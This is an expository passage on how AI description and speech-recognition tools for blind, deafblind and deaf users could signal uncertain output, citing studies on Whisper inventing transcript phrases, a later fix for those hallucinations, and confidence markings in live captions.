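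Sound could warn users without adding words. Chen and colleagues suggest reading doubtful claims more quietly or at a different pitch, and using a vibration to signal conflicting descriptions during navigation, but they did not test these ideas. Most of their participants were open to them but considered text sufficient. One disliked the idea after struggling to interpret the tones that Microsoft's Seeing AI app uses to indicate how dark a room is.

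Each of these signals has a limitation. A quieter voice is easy to miss on a noisy street and could obscure the word the user needs to check. A tone competes with the speech and with sounds that a blind pedestrian uses to navigate. A vibration can warn someone to stop, but it cannot easily indicate which of four claims is doubtful. A deafblind person reading a Braille display would miss a warning given only by voice, so the text needs to include it too.

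For most tasks, the best warning is probably a short message that identifies the doubtful item, such as an unreadable strength, with details available on request. The app could then explain what to do next, since a good instruction would reduce some of the uncertainty. Participants in Alharbi and colleagues' study wanted guidance while taking the photograph, such as an instruction to rotate a bottle when the text runs around its side. They found existing cues such as "left edge visible" hard to use because they don't indicate which way to move the camera or how far.

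### Invented words in transcripts and captions

Speech recognition systems can also produce fluent text with no basis in the recording. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The transcripts contained entire invented phrases or sentences in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from speakers without it. About 38% of the inventions were potentially harmful, for example because they added violence or false claims about people. Inventions were more common in recordings with long pauses, which are typical of aphasia.

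These tests took place in 2023, and later work has reduced the problem. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) traced more than three quarters of the hallucinations on recordings without speech to three of the 20 attention heads in one part of the model. Retraining those heads cut these hallucinations by over 80%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary speech. The 2025 tests used street noises and audiobooks, so they do not show how much speakers with aphasia would benefit.

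A captioning system can mark words that its speech recogniser gave a low probability. Berke, Caulfield and Huenerfauth (2017) compared ways of marking them in two studies with 21 and 107 deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Participants were interested in seeing the recogniser's confidence, but they preferred familiar captions without the markings and worried that changes in the text's appearance would distract them. The studies did not test whether the markings helped people notice errors.

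Live captions leave little time to act on a warning. If a person speaks 150 words a minute and the system marks one word in ten as uncertain, the reader sees a marked word every four seconds while new text keeps arriving. Marking only uncertain names, numbers and negations, where mistakes often change the meaning, would give the reader fewer warnings to check.

Checking for low word probabilities may also miss sentences that a speech recogniser has invented. Once the recogniser has produced the first few words of a common phrase, it can assign high probabilities to the rest even if nobody is speaking. A separate voice detector could flag text that appears during silence. This check would be particularly useful for people with aphasia, whose long pauses make such errors more likely.

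Deaf users of sound-recognition apps, which announce noises such as alarms, already check for false alerts by asking hearing people they trust, according to a study that Alharbi and colleagues cite. If a screen shows both people in a conversation which word is in doubt, the speaker can confirm or correct it. A speaker with aphasia may need more time, or a simple choice between two versions of the word.
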